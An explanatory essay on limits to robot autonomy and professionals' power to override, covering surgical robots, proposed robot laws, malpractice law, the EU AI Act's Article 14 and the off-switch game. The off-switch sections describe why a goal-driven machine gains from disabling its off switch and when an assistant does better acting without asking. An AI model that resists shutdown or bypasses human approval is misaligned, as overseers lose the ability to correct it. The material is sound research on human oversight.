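# Limits on robot autonomy and the professional's power to override

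## What it means to limit a robot's autonomy and to override it

Robots mill bone, move goods through factories and drive cars on public roads, and software recommends diagnoses and treatments. In many of these settings, a trained person is still responsible for the result, such as a surgeon, a nurse, a pilot or a technician who watches vehicles from a control room. Laws, technical standards and the machines' own designs protect that person's position by limiting the machine's autonomy, which is its ability to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. They also give the person an override, a decision or action that takes precedence over what the machine recommends or is doing. Human oversight is a broader term for arrangements in which a person monitors a system and can intervene. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

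A limit on a robot's autonomy works even when nobody is paying attention, but it protects only against dangers its designer foresaw. An override can deal with a danger nobody foresaw, if somebody notices it in time and can act. Most rules combine the two, and much of the disagreement is about how much a rule can rely on the override.

### A robot that mills bone

In a total knee replacement, the surgeon cuts away the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and fits artificial parts to what remains. With the TSolution One, made by the Californian company THINK Surgical, a robot does the cutting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for knees in October 2019, and Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019), a copy of the clearance file, describes how the system works. The surgeon plans the operation beforehand on a workstation that builds a three-dimensional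 model of the patient's bones from a CT scan. The surgeon chooses an implant from a library and positions it on the model. The plan then becomes a fixed control file for the robot's arm.

During registration in the operating room, the surgical team touches points on the real bone with a probe so that the computer can match the bone to the model. The arm then mills the bone to the plan. The surgeon has a control pendant with a stop button that mechanically locks down when pressed. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, a 2026 study of a robot of the same type, describes the surgeon's job during milling as supervising, protecting the soft tissue around the joint and making sure bone debris comes out.

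Such an arrangement is usually called supervised autonomy. The robot carries out a task by itself, while a professional plans the task, decides whether it goes ahead, and can intervene.

### Autonomy by degrees and by function

Writers on surgery disagree about how autonomous such a robot is. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*, a review, calls the TSolution One's predecessor, ROBODOC, fully autonomous because it cuts without direct manual input from the surgeon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, place ROBODOC at only the third of six levels on a scale for surgical robots. Their rating is lower because it covers the whole operation, most of which the surgeon still plans and directs, and not just the cutting.

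Their own definition explains the disagreement. A machine has operational autonomy if it can carry out one or more tasks without human intervention, and only with respect to those tasks. A thermostat qualifies. Calling a machine autonomous in this sense doesn't imply that it has consciousness or intentions, and the term means little unless the task is specified.

Even a single task can be divided into functions. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), guidance for manufacturers from the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses four to describe a device's degree of autonomy: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In the knee operation, the software and the surgeon generate options together, since the software supplies the bone model and the implant library while the surgeon tries out positions. The surgeon selects an option, and the robot executes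 it once the milling starts. Both monitor the work, as the system has markers for restoring the registration if the bone moves and the surgeon watches the tissue. By contrast, a program that reads head scans for bleeding generates a finding, with a probability attached, and executes nothing.

The split matters because some functions are less safe to automate than others. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used almost the same four functions in an experiment with thirty people on a simulated control task. While the automation worked, they performed best when the computer carried out the chosen action. When it failed, they recovered less well if they had been taken out of that part of the task. The experiment was a laboratory simulation and did not involve surgery, but a milling robot takes over the same function when it operates on a knee.

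The habit of ranking machines by level of autonomy, meaning how much they do without a person, goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Its scale for remotely controlled underwater vehicles had ten steps, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without reference to anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later allowed one system to have different levels for different functions, which suits the knee robot much better than a single number does. Surgery, road transport and other fields have since drawn up their own scales, and a "level 3" in one does not correspond to a "level 3" in another.

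### Four ways to limit what a machine does alone

The simplest way to limit a robot's autonomy is to restrict the tasks it may perform. The FDA cleared the TSolution One to prepare the lower end of the thigh bone and the upper end of the shin bone in a first knee replacement, for use with one named implant system. An earlier version had clearance for hips. Although the mechanical arm was essentially the same, the company had to add tools, modify the software and run a clinical study before surgeons could use it on knees.

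A spatial limit confines the machine, or its dangerous part, to a region. Bone-cutting robots do this in several ways. The TSolution One's arm follows a path that the control file fixes in advance. With other robots, the surgeon moves the arm, which resists at the edge of the planned cut. The NAVIO, a handheld cutter, moves freely, but *A novel handheld robotic-assisted system for unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* explains that the system disables cutting outside the permitted space. It either pulls the spinning tip back behind a guard or slows it to a stop.

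The accuracy of such a boundary depends on the registration. If the bone shifts and nobody corrects the registration, the boundary no longer lies where the surgeon planned it. This is one reason surgical robots were used on bone early. Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast ROBODOC, a bone-surgery robot already in clinical use when they wrote, with an experimental robot that stitched pig intestine. Bone is rigid, so measurements stay valid, whereas soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow.

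They also argue that where a robot corrects the surgeon's movements, for instance by keeping an instrument out of a forbidden region, the surgeon must be able to override the correction. But a boundary that the surgeon can push through protects the patient less well against the surgeon's own slips, so a designer has to judge whether the surgeon or the robot is more likely to make a mistake.

A time limit lets a machine act alone for a set period, or up to a set point, and then makes it wait for a person. For example, a manufacturer could make a surgical robot stop after milling the thigh bone until the surgeon releases it to start on the shin bone. The longer a machine runs unattended, the more its surroundings may have changed since a person last made a decision about them. For this reason, Amoroso and Tamburrini include the time frame of an attack among the factors that determine how much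 human control an autonomous weapon needs.

The remaining kind of limit reserves certain decisions for a person. With the knee robot, a person decides where the implant goes. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a program could suggest targets but a person would choose among them, with exceptions only by international agreement, such as for defences against incoming missiles. Even if the machine stays the same, the person can end up making the decision only formally, by approving every proposal without reading it.

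### What a person can do to override

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what happens when the person does nothing. They call the person's contribution a gate if the machine cannot proceed without it, and a switch if the machine proceeds anyway and the person can only intervene. Scales of autonomy tend to hide this difference. On the version that Parasuraman and colleagues published, a computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it acts. A distracted supervisor therefore blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6, even though the levels are adjacent.

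In the knee operation, the robot cannot start milling until the surgeon approves the plan. The surgeon can refuse at this stage with little consequence, because nothing has happened to the patient yet. But the surgeon is judging only a plan, so approval cannot cover whatever goes wrong once the cutting begins.

When a machine only gives advice, a person overrides it by disregarding that advice. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a program that assesses university applications. They suggest it may be enough if the person in charge can overwrite or ignore the assessment and report the problem to the supplier. A factory robot working beside people needs a stop button or a manual control.

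Stopping is the narrowest override, since the person halts the machine without directing what it does next. It works well when the machine is harmless at rest, but an aircraft cannot safely stop in flight. A surgical milling arm is mostly harmless once stopped, though the patient is left with a partly cut bone and the surgeon has to decide how to finish.

Redirecting a robot while it is acting requires more of both the surgeon and the robot. *New Technologies in Knee Arthroplasty* notes that the surgeon can use an autonomous knee robot's emergency switch to stop the procedure or adjust the plan. Adjusting the plan requires the robot to accept a new one partway through. The surgeon may instead take over the work by hand. Passing control from machine to person, or back, is called a handover.

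A person can also reverse some actions afterwards. An admissions office can withdraw a wrongful rejection, although with some embarrassment and delay, so a slow reviewer is still useful there. Nobody can put back bone that a robot has milled away, so in surgery a person has to intervene before or during the harm.

Finally, a person may change what the machine does in future. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which a designer might notice that a system's performance is drifting and retrain it. A person can also make the change before any error occurs. Baum and Laux describe a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene. Someone who can adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand still has some control. Redirection and changes to future behaviour both count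 as correction, an intervention that alters what the machine does instead of only halting it.

Different people often hold these powers. A radiologist can correct one patient's report but usually cannot retrain the program that drafted it. In the scheme that Gaube and colleagues propose, the radiologist therefore also passes the pattern of errors on to people who can retrain the program.

### When an override is usable

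A person with a formal power to override a robot can use it only if they notice the problem, understand it, have time to act, have a control that works and have the authority to use it. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 59% of the time. The conditions are not independent, however. A shortage of time, for example, makes a problem harder to understand as well as harder to act on.

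Whether a person notices a problem depends on the signals that reach them. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. This is harder when cues are hidden, late or scattered over several screens. Boredom also makes it harder, because people are poor at watching a process in which nothing happens. A surgeon beside the knee robot can see soft tissue getting near the tool, but may have no such visible sign of a registration error. Under the IEC's guidance, manufacturers of more autonomous devices should therefore consider whether the operator can detect malfunctions and errors.

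Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, makes the machine's errors harder to notice. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is most likely with a reliable machine, because turning one's attention elsewhere is then nearly always reasonable.

To understand the problem, the person needs a fair idea of what the machine is doing, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. Sterz and colleagues hold that this knowledge need not be perfect, only good enough to reduce the risk. Deskilling, the loss of a professional's own ability through reliance on a machine, weakens this understanding. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Baum and Laux draw on her analysis to argue that the work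 left to people often becomes more demanding just as they get less practice at it. A surgeon who always lets the robot cut, for example, may one day have to finish a half-milled knee by hand.

How much time a person has to intervene depends partly on the robot's design. Sterz and colleagues accept that someone who hits a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker, has made a real decision. But they doubt that a person with a few seconds to respond to a warning will always know enough to respond well, and a control that works for only a split second may be useless to anyone. Lack of time is especially a problem in a handover, because the person has to understand the situation before taking control.

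The control must also have an effect when used. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to give influence, such as pressing a broken stop button or making interventions that others in the workplace routinely ignore. A button that halts an entire production line is still a real control, even if people are reluctant to press it.

That reluctance matters for authority, which includes more than formal permission. Gaube and colleagues list access rights alongside skill and willingness to act, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Sterz and colleagues make willingness a separate requirement, meaning that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. They give the example of an employer who weakens that willingness by requiring staff to file a report each time they overrule the system.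 Some staff will then let a doubtful output stand because they expect to have trouble justifying the override.

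## Proposals that robots should assist professionals and answer to them

Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942) gave its robots three laws. A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people's orders unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. Any person can command such a robot, but the robot judges whether an order is too harmful to follow. More recent proposals put most of the duties on the people who build and use robots, and give more detail on whose orders should count and why a person's judgment should prevail over the machine's.

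### Murphy and Woods on roles and handovers

In 2009, the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, a specialist in automation safety, published three laws to replace Asimov's. In substance, as Gorder (2009) reported in *Want responsible robotics?*, they are:

1. Nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics".
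2. Robots must respond to people in ways that suit those people's roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that this still allows a smooth transfer of control and does not conflict with the first two laws.

Asimov's first law requires a robot that can recognise people, read their intentions and foresee harm. Murphy and Woods thought that the robots of 2009 could do none of this reliably. Their other objection, which is more convincing today, is that a robot is legally a product, so after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. Their own first law therefore places the duty on whoever deploys the robot, and it covers the people who work with the robot as well as the machine. Deploying a well-built robot with an untrained supervisor would break this law. So would deploying one whose designers had no plan for a lost radio link,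 because designers know that disturbances will happen even if they cannot predict each one.

Asimov's rule of obedience also doesn't say whose orders count. A delivery robot in a hospital meets nurses, patients, visitors and perhaps a thief. Murphy and Woods want a person's role to determine how far the robot must comply and how it answers. It might ignore a hacker completely. If an order exceeds the speaker's authority, it might politely ask for a superior to confirm it. Gorder adds that robots would understand human orders only to a limited extent, so designers should have them respond to a suitable set of orders from a limited number of people. A rule about roles is more necessary now that software understands ordinary speech far better than it did in 2009, because a robot could follow instructions from people who have no authority to give them.

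People in different roles can also have different powers to override a robot. A hospital could let anyone in the operating theatre halt a milling arm but let only the surgeon restart it or change the plan. Murphy and Woods leave such choices to designers and don't say what a robot should do when two people with authority disagree. "Respond" is also weaker than "obey". Murphy and Woods accept that a person will not always have complete control. For example, a pilot may be unable to override some of the software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits, because there is too little time to react.

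Murphy and Woods base their third law on experience with remote control. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot works through a camera and a delayed link, often while tired or overloaded. They compare a robot without reflexes to an astronaut who must ask mission control for permission to duck. Guarded motion, a remedy engineers have known since the 1960s, lets a person drive the robot while its software blocks dangerous moves unless the person explicitly orders them. Woods told Gorder, for example, that a robot should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. Without that exception, the operator could not override the robot's reflex in the rare case where there is a good reason to.

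The transfer also has to be smooth. A robot can protect itself up to the limit of its abilities and then abruptly hand control to a person who has not been following events. Research on automation had already linked such handovers to failures, so Murphy and Woods ask designers to work out in advance which situations call for a transfer and how each side should carry it out. This means extra work for the builders of capable robots, since a robot that does more by itself has to give the person more information when it hands over control. If a knee robot stopped because the bone had moved, for instance, it would have to show the surgeon which cuts it had finished and where the bone now was.

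The first law still has a difficulty because professional standards change. If a machine came to do better without interference, the highest standard might be to leave it alone. Murphy and Woods tell designers to identify when the robot is better informed or more capable than the person, but they don't say how much of the work the professional should then keep.

### Pasquale on complementing professionals

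Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Brooklyn Law School, thinks professionals should keep a central role. *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, sets out four laws for the people who build robots. The first is that "Robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them." The others forbid machines that counterfeit humanity or intensify arms races, and require every system to identify its creators, controllers and owners. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament had taken a position close to the first law, that decisions about robotic surgery should stay with the surgeon.

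Pasquale would have machines take over dangerous or degrading work, with fair pay and a route into other roles for the people who do it now. He accepts robotic meatcutters but has doubts about robotic day care. In *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, a review of the book, Squitieri notes that Pasquale's broad idea of a profession includes many unionised workers. Squitieri finds no sharp definition and concludes that the test is roughly whether the occupation is a fulfilling vocation.

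In an earlier Robohub essay, *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it* (2016), Pasquale is more specific about what professionals should control. He argues that doctors should be able to inspect the data that go into medical software, restrict the contexts in which it is used and demand outputs that do not disadvantage particular groups. These powers apply to a system as a whole, but in an interview with Lawrence Joseph he went further and said that any AI must have responsible persons "who can check any action it may take". That is much harder to achieve, especially with a machine that acts faster than anyone can follow.

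Pasquale's case for the first law starts from disagreement over the goals of professional work. A doctor may have to choose between extending a patient's life and making the remaining time bearable. A lawyer owes loyalty to both the client and the court. In *Automating the Professions*, for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pasquale argues that no single measure of success covers such choices and that a human should be directly responsible for them. In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Pasquale (2019) describes good practice as integrating facts with values, and says that replacing professionals would mean reducing their work to something simpler.

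On this view, the danger is that developers choose a goal because they can measure it. Squitieri repeats an example from Pasquale's earlier work: data suggest that poorer patients do worse after organ transplants, so a program that aims for successful outcomes may recommend against treating them further, even if their difficulties come from lack of money. Orthopaedics has the same problem on a smaller scale. Pasquale told Mason on the podcast *New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale* that it is hard to say how well surgery has worked compared with drugs or exercise, partly because patients can report pain in so many ways. An engineer can measure how closely a robot's cuts match the plan, but that doesn't show whether the patient needed a new knee.

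Pasquale also values local knowledge. A program might schedule a multiplication lesson for the afternoon, but a teacher who sees that unusually warm weather has made the children restless might move it. Professionals will judge such things differently, and he wants their judgments to inform and check one another instead of being replaced by a single central program.

Professionals are also easier to hold to account. Pasquale admits that they make mistakes and have biases, but so do the people who write the software. As Squitieri reads him, Pasquale prefers the errors of an identifiable person who serves the community to those of distant developers behind a complicated corporate structure. That preference is reasonable when the two make similar numbers of errors, but it becomes harder to defend if the local professional harms many more people.

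Finally, he thinks expertise is worth keeping because it benefits workers and society. He told Joseph that professions spread power over a field among the people who work in it, whereas only a few technology firms have the data and money to build a robot doctor. He also wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books that medicine needs physicians to override machines that err now and to develop better ones later.

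These premises support different arrangements. Disputed values are a reason for a person to set the goal, which can happen before the machine starts. Local knowledge matters in individual cases, so it is a reason to let the professional correct single decisions. One accountable supervisor might answer for dozens of machines without knowing much about any particular patient. Maintaining expertise requires regular practice, including on cases the machine could have handled alone. A rule that merely keeps a professional employed could satisfy one of these aims and fail the others.

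### If the machine does better

Richard and Daniel Susskind, whose book Pasquale was reviewing in that essay, expect the opposite outcome. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018) describes one future in which technology makes professionals more efficient and another in which machines gradually take over their tasks. The Susskinds expect both to happen for some time, but the takeover to dominate in the long run. They also think professionals misjudge the threat because of what they call the AI Fallacy, the belief that a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks.

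The Susskinds use chess as an example. When they built legal advice software in the 1980s, they assumed that no machine would beat the best players, because a champion could not explain his intuition well enough for anyone to program it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov without any such explanation, by considering up to 330 million moves a second. The Susskinds argue that if a machine can likewise match a professional's results by another route, it doesn't matter that it lacks what a doctor would call judgment.

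This is a good answer to anyone who says that machines cannot do professional work. Pasquale partly relied on that claim in 2016, when he pointed to diagnostic apps that had failed to prove their accuracy, and this part of his case weakens as the software improves. His point about values holds up better, because people have no agreed standard for choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one, whereas chess has an agreed definition of winning. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Brooklyn Law School's *Humanizing Automation* (2021), another review of Pasquale's book, replies that radiologists do much more than search for tumours. Still, a machine could beat them at that search, and a patient would then have good reason to want it used.

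The distinction between complementing and replacing is also less clear than Pasquale's law suggests. In a Gresham College lecture, Susskind (2025) applied it to the tasks that make up a job. Technology can displace people from one task while increasing demand for them in others. Pasquale's own example of anaesthesia shows both effects. He told Mason that companies had marketed robots as replacements for anaesthesiologists but struggled to get regulatory approval. He said one anaesthesiologist could instead monitor several machines. The machines then complement the doctor who remains, but the hospital may need fewer anaesthesiologists, and each patient gets a smaller share of the doctor's attention.

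Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that American malpractice law will require doctors to use a machine once it is demonstrably better at diagnosis than they are. The law judges doctors against a standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the field would do, and they expect that standard to include using the better machine. A doctor who overrides the machine then takes a serious legal risk, because a patient who does badly can point to the machine's better average record. Doctors therefore have a strong reason never to override it, even though they formally still can.

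Froomkin and colleagues nevertheless want doctors to stay involved, mainly to protect future medical knowledge. Machines learn from records of diagnoses, treatments and results. If nearly all of those records come from decisions that machines made, a system that has settled on a mediocre treatment may never receive the data that would reveal a better one. Demand for specialists would also fall, so fewer people would have the training to notice the problem. Froomkin and colleagues call this a diagnostic monoculture. An individual patient may be better off when the doctor defers to the machine, but future patients benefit when doctors sometimes decide differently.

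Several legal changes could reduce the pressure on doctors to defer to the machine. A court or legislature could declare that overruling the machine is not malpractice unless the doctor was grossly negligent, while leaving doctors liable if they failed to overrule it when they should have. Froomkin and colleagues worry that doctors would then overrule the machine too often. Compared with relying on the machine alone, patients would be worse off when a doctor overruled a correct diagnosis, but no worse off when a doctor let an incorrect one stand. Froomkin and colleagues favour defining the standard of care as the machine plus meaningful review by a doctor. A doctor who overruled the machine would then have to show that the decision was appropriate on the facts, as with any other medical decision.

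They admit that this would be expensive, that some people might be unable to afford care as a result, and that their solution has "more than enough of a whiff of the Luddite". Their solution may also fail to produce the data they want. A doctor's correction improves the machine only if the doctor was right, and such corrections will become rarer as the machine becomes more accurate.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, disputes the first step of their argument. Berz holds that legal responsibility should depend on whether the institution has validated the system and whether its outputs can be explained, not on average performance alone, partly because an overall improvement can hide systematic harm to minority groups. Under this proposal, the clinician remains the accountable decision-maker, which gives some legal protection to a doctor who overrides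 a generally superior system for a patient it serves badly.

### The charge of protecting incumbents

Anyone who argues that professionals should keep their position must address the suspicion that professionals benefit most from it. Susskind and Susskind describe the professions as a grand bargain, in which society lets certain groups provide a service, often exclusively, and trusts them to look after the relevant knowledge. They think the bargain now fails because most people cannot afford first-rate professionals, or any at all. According to LSE Review of Books, they conclude that society has a moral obligation to change how people get expert knowledge. On this view, a rule against replacing doctors helps doctors at the expense of people who have no doctor.

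Pasquale replies with an idea from the sociologist Eliot Freidson, that professionalism curbs the worst excesses of market competition. Society gives professionals some independence from employers and shareholders because it has made them responsible for protecting values other than profit. Pasquale would also extend professional status to more workers, which guilds don't usually do. He suggests raising taxes on the wealthy to pay for poorer people's access to human experts. He doubts that automation would make things more equal, pointing out that the most sophisticated legal software mostly serves wealthy corporations.

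The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix also answers the Susskinds. The usual assumption is that wholesale automation of legal services is legitimate if it improves quality and access in an accountable way. Delacroix argues that the default should instead be systems that help lawyers live up to their particular responsibility, and that those who propose wholesale automation should have to justify it.

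These replies give good reasons for making someone independent of the machine's owner answerable for its use. They don't show that this person must belong to an existing profession with its present fees and entry rules. They also don't help people who have no realistic way to see a doctor and could only use a medical app, unless governments pay for the doctors. The charge seems weakest for tasks like robotic surgery, where the patient needs a hospital anyway and the surgeon's supervision is only part of the cost.

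Pasquale's law would also need enforcement. Squitieri points out that if a professional association adopted it voluntarily, its members' costs would rise relative to those of robots, so the law needs government backing. Pasquale has suggested independent agencies. Squitieri would give more of the work to the American states, objecting that a single federal regulator could impose the same uniformity that Pasquale fears from a central program.

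### The off-switch game

Neither set of laws explains why a capable machine would let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a mathematical problem. A machine with a fixed goal usually achieves less of it if it is switched off, so disabling the switch can help it achieve almost any goal, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

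The game has one robot and one person. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth some amount $U$ to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot aims for the best result for the person, but it is unsure what the person wants, in the sense that it doesn't know $U$ and only has probabilities for its possible values.

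Suppose first that the person always decides correctly. If the action is good, the person allows it and the robot has lost nothing by waiting. If the action is bad, the person stops it and avoids the harm. Waiting therefore never does worse than acting at once, and it does better whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the gain from waiting as

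$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the robot's probabilities and $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action worth $U$. The first term is the average result of waiting. The second is the best the robot can do without the person, by either acting or switching itself off.

The person's decision is useful to the robot because it carries information about $U$. If lightning triggered the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and could do no better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. A robot that is certain of $U$ also has nothing to learn. It loses nothing by waiting if the person always decides correctly, but it does better by ignoring the switch if the person sometimes makes mistakes, so an overconfident robot is hard to correct.

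Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler could not tell whether it was driving badly. To study less extreme cases, they model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

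At $\beta$ close to zero the person is almost always right, and at a very large $\beta$ the person is tossing a coin. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is the slope of $\pi$, so its average reflects how closely the person's decisions follow the action's real value. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks if the person often overrules the robot when it has good reason to expect a clearly good or bad result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the normal distribution and this error pattern are usually unrealistic.

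A designer might try to protect the off switch by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. The robot would then wait more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it would also be less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### How good the person has to be

A small example shows how the machine's quality and the person's quality interact. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. A machine that always acts averages 9 − 5 = 4. A machine that defers to a person who never errs averages 9, because the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones.

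Now let the person err at rate $e$ in both directions, stopping that share of the good actions and allowing that share of the bad ones. Deferring then gives

$$0.9(1-e)(10) - 0.1e(50) = 9 - 14e$$

This is better than 4 only if $e$ is below 5/14, or about 36%. Even a rather poor supervisor is worth having.

If the machine improves until the bad case has a probability of 1%, acting alone gives 9.4. Deferring gives 9.9 − 10.4$e$, which is better only if the supervisor's error rate $e$ is below about 5%. A supervisor who errs 20% of the time therefore makes the new machine's results worse, although the same supervisor improved the old machine's results.

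| Chance of the bad case | Machine alone | With a perfect person | Deferring helps if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | about 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | about 5% |

Supervision does harm mainly by stopping good actions. When a supervisor misses a bad action, the result is the same as it would have been without a supervisor, as Froomkin and colleagues observed of doctors who fail to correct a diagnosis. A wrong stop loses a benefit, and good actions make up more of the total as the machine improves. In the off-switch game with $\beta$ set at 10, the person allows fewer than 1% of the bad actions but stops about 27% of the good ones. With the older machine, deferring to that person gives about 6.5, compared with 4 without deferring. With the better machine, deferring gives only about 7.2, compared with 9.4 without it, even though the person still catches almost every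 disaster.

The fewer errors a machine makes, the more accurate its supervisor must be for overrides to help, yet automation bias and deskilling may be making supervisors less accurate. Trials of clinicians working with AI can measure how well particular groups perform, but supervisors specifically need to be able to tell the machine's rare mistakes from its many correct decisions.

A low error rate does not settle the matter by itself, because the size of the harm counts as well. If the bad case has a probability of 1% but costs 500 instead of 50, deferring helps whenever the person errs less than about 34% of the time. In general, with a probability $p$ of a loss $L$ and otherwise a gain $G$, an override helps if

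$$e < \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)G}$$

provided that the machine would otherwise act. An improvement that removes minor errors but leaves rare catastrophes in place therefore has little effect on the case for a supervisor.

The calculation leaves out the burden of asking a person to review an action. In the example, the most that a person with perfect judgment can add falls from 5 to 0.5, so reviewing every action stops being worthwhile once the burden of each review exceeds 0.5 in the same units. The calculation also assumes that the robot waits for an answer, which makes the switch a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. But a surgeon with a stop button usually has to interrupt a machine that is already moving. Stopping it then doesn't return the result to zero, because the patient is left with, for example, a half-milled knee.

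In the game, the person holding the switch is also the one whose interests count. But a surgeon decides on behalf of a patient, and can misjudge either what the patient wants or what the robot is doing, so the error rate has to include both kinds of mistake. Pasquale's point about contested values applies here, because it may be impossible to say what the correct decision was, in which case nobody can calculate the error rate.

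So far the person has known everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption, and find that an assistant may do best by sometimes acting without asking, even when the person reasons perfectly. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

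| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The person would wrongly refuse the older code on version 1.0, and the assistant knows enough to avoid that mistake.

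Garber and colleagues also prove that one side can make the decision alone, without any loss, if it already knows everything relevant that the other side knows or if the other side can communicate all its observations. Partial improvements in knowledge or communication have less predictable effects. Giving the person more information can even lead the best-performing assistant to defer less often. In knee surgery, the robot has precise measurements of its own position, while the surgeon can see the soft tissue and has talked to the patient, so neither knows everything the other does.

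Local knowledge can therefore justify an override even when the machine is better on average. Suppose the improved machine's 1% of bad cases all fall within one tenth of patients, such as a minority group of the kind that concerns Berz, and a clinician can recognise these patients. The chance of a bad result within that group is 10%, so the clinician's override still helps there at any error rate below about 36%. An override can only harm the other patients, because the machine already gets their cases right.

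## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes the override a legal duty. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, with the heaviest requirements for those it classifies as high-risk. One of these requirements is human oversight, set out in Article 14, which does not apply yet. The article's wording is very general because it covers both recruitment software and surgical robots.

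The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is that the AI is a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment under EU legislation listed in the Act. The second is that the AI is used in an area listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or education. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first. The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A milling arm that follows a fixed control file may therefore fall outside it, while a trained model that plans the cuts from a scan would probably be covered.

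### The duties in Article 14

Most of Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For a surgical robot, the manufacturer would be the provider, the hospital would be the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), and the surgeon would normally be the overseer. The Act obliges the manufacturer and the hospital to make an override possible, but it does not give the surgeon a personal right to override the robot.

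Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during both normal use and foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and data quality. A provider is therefore not supposed to sell an inaccurate system and rely on the overseer to catch its mistakes.

Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A stop button is a built-in measure. If a manufacturer could not make its robot detect that a bone had shifted, it might instruct the hospital to recheck the registration at set points in the operation. Such an instruction is cheaper for the manufacturer than a built-in measure,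 but it relies on a busy surgical team to do the check every time.

Article 14 then lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. For a program that reads head scans, this might mean knowing that it performs poorly on patients who have had brain surgery, and that a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of bleeding.

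The provider must also enable the overseer "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. This is a modest aim, because experiments with clinicians suggest that a radiologist can know about the bias and still trust the program too much. A provider might meet the requirement with a warning in the manual. Making the radiologist record an opinion before seeing the program's would help more, but the article does not require that.

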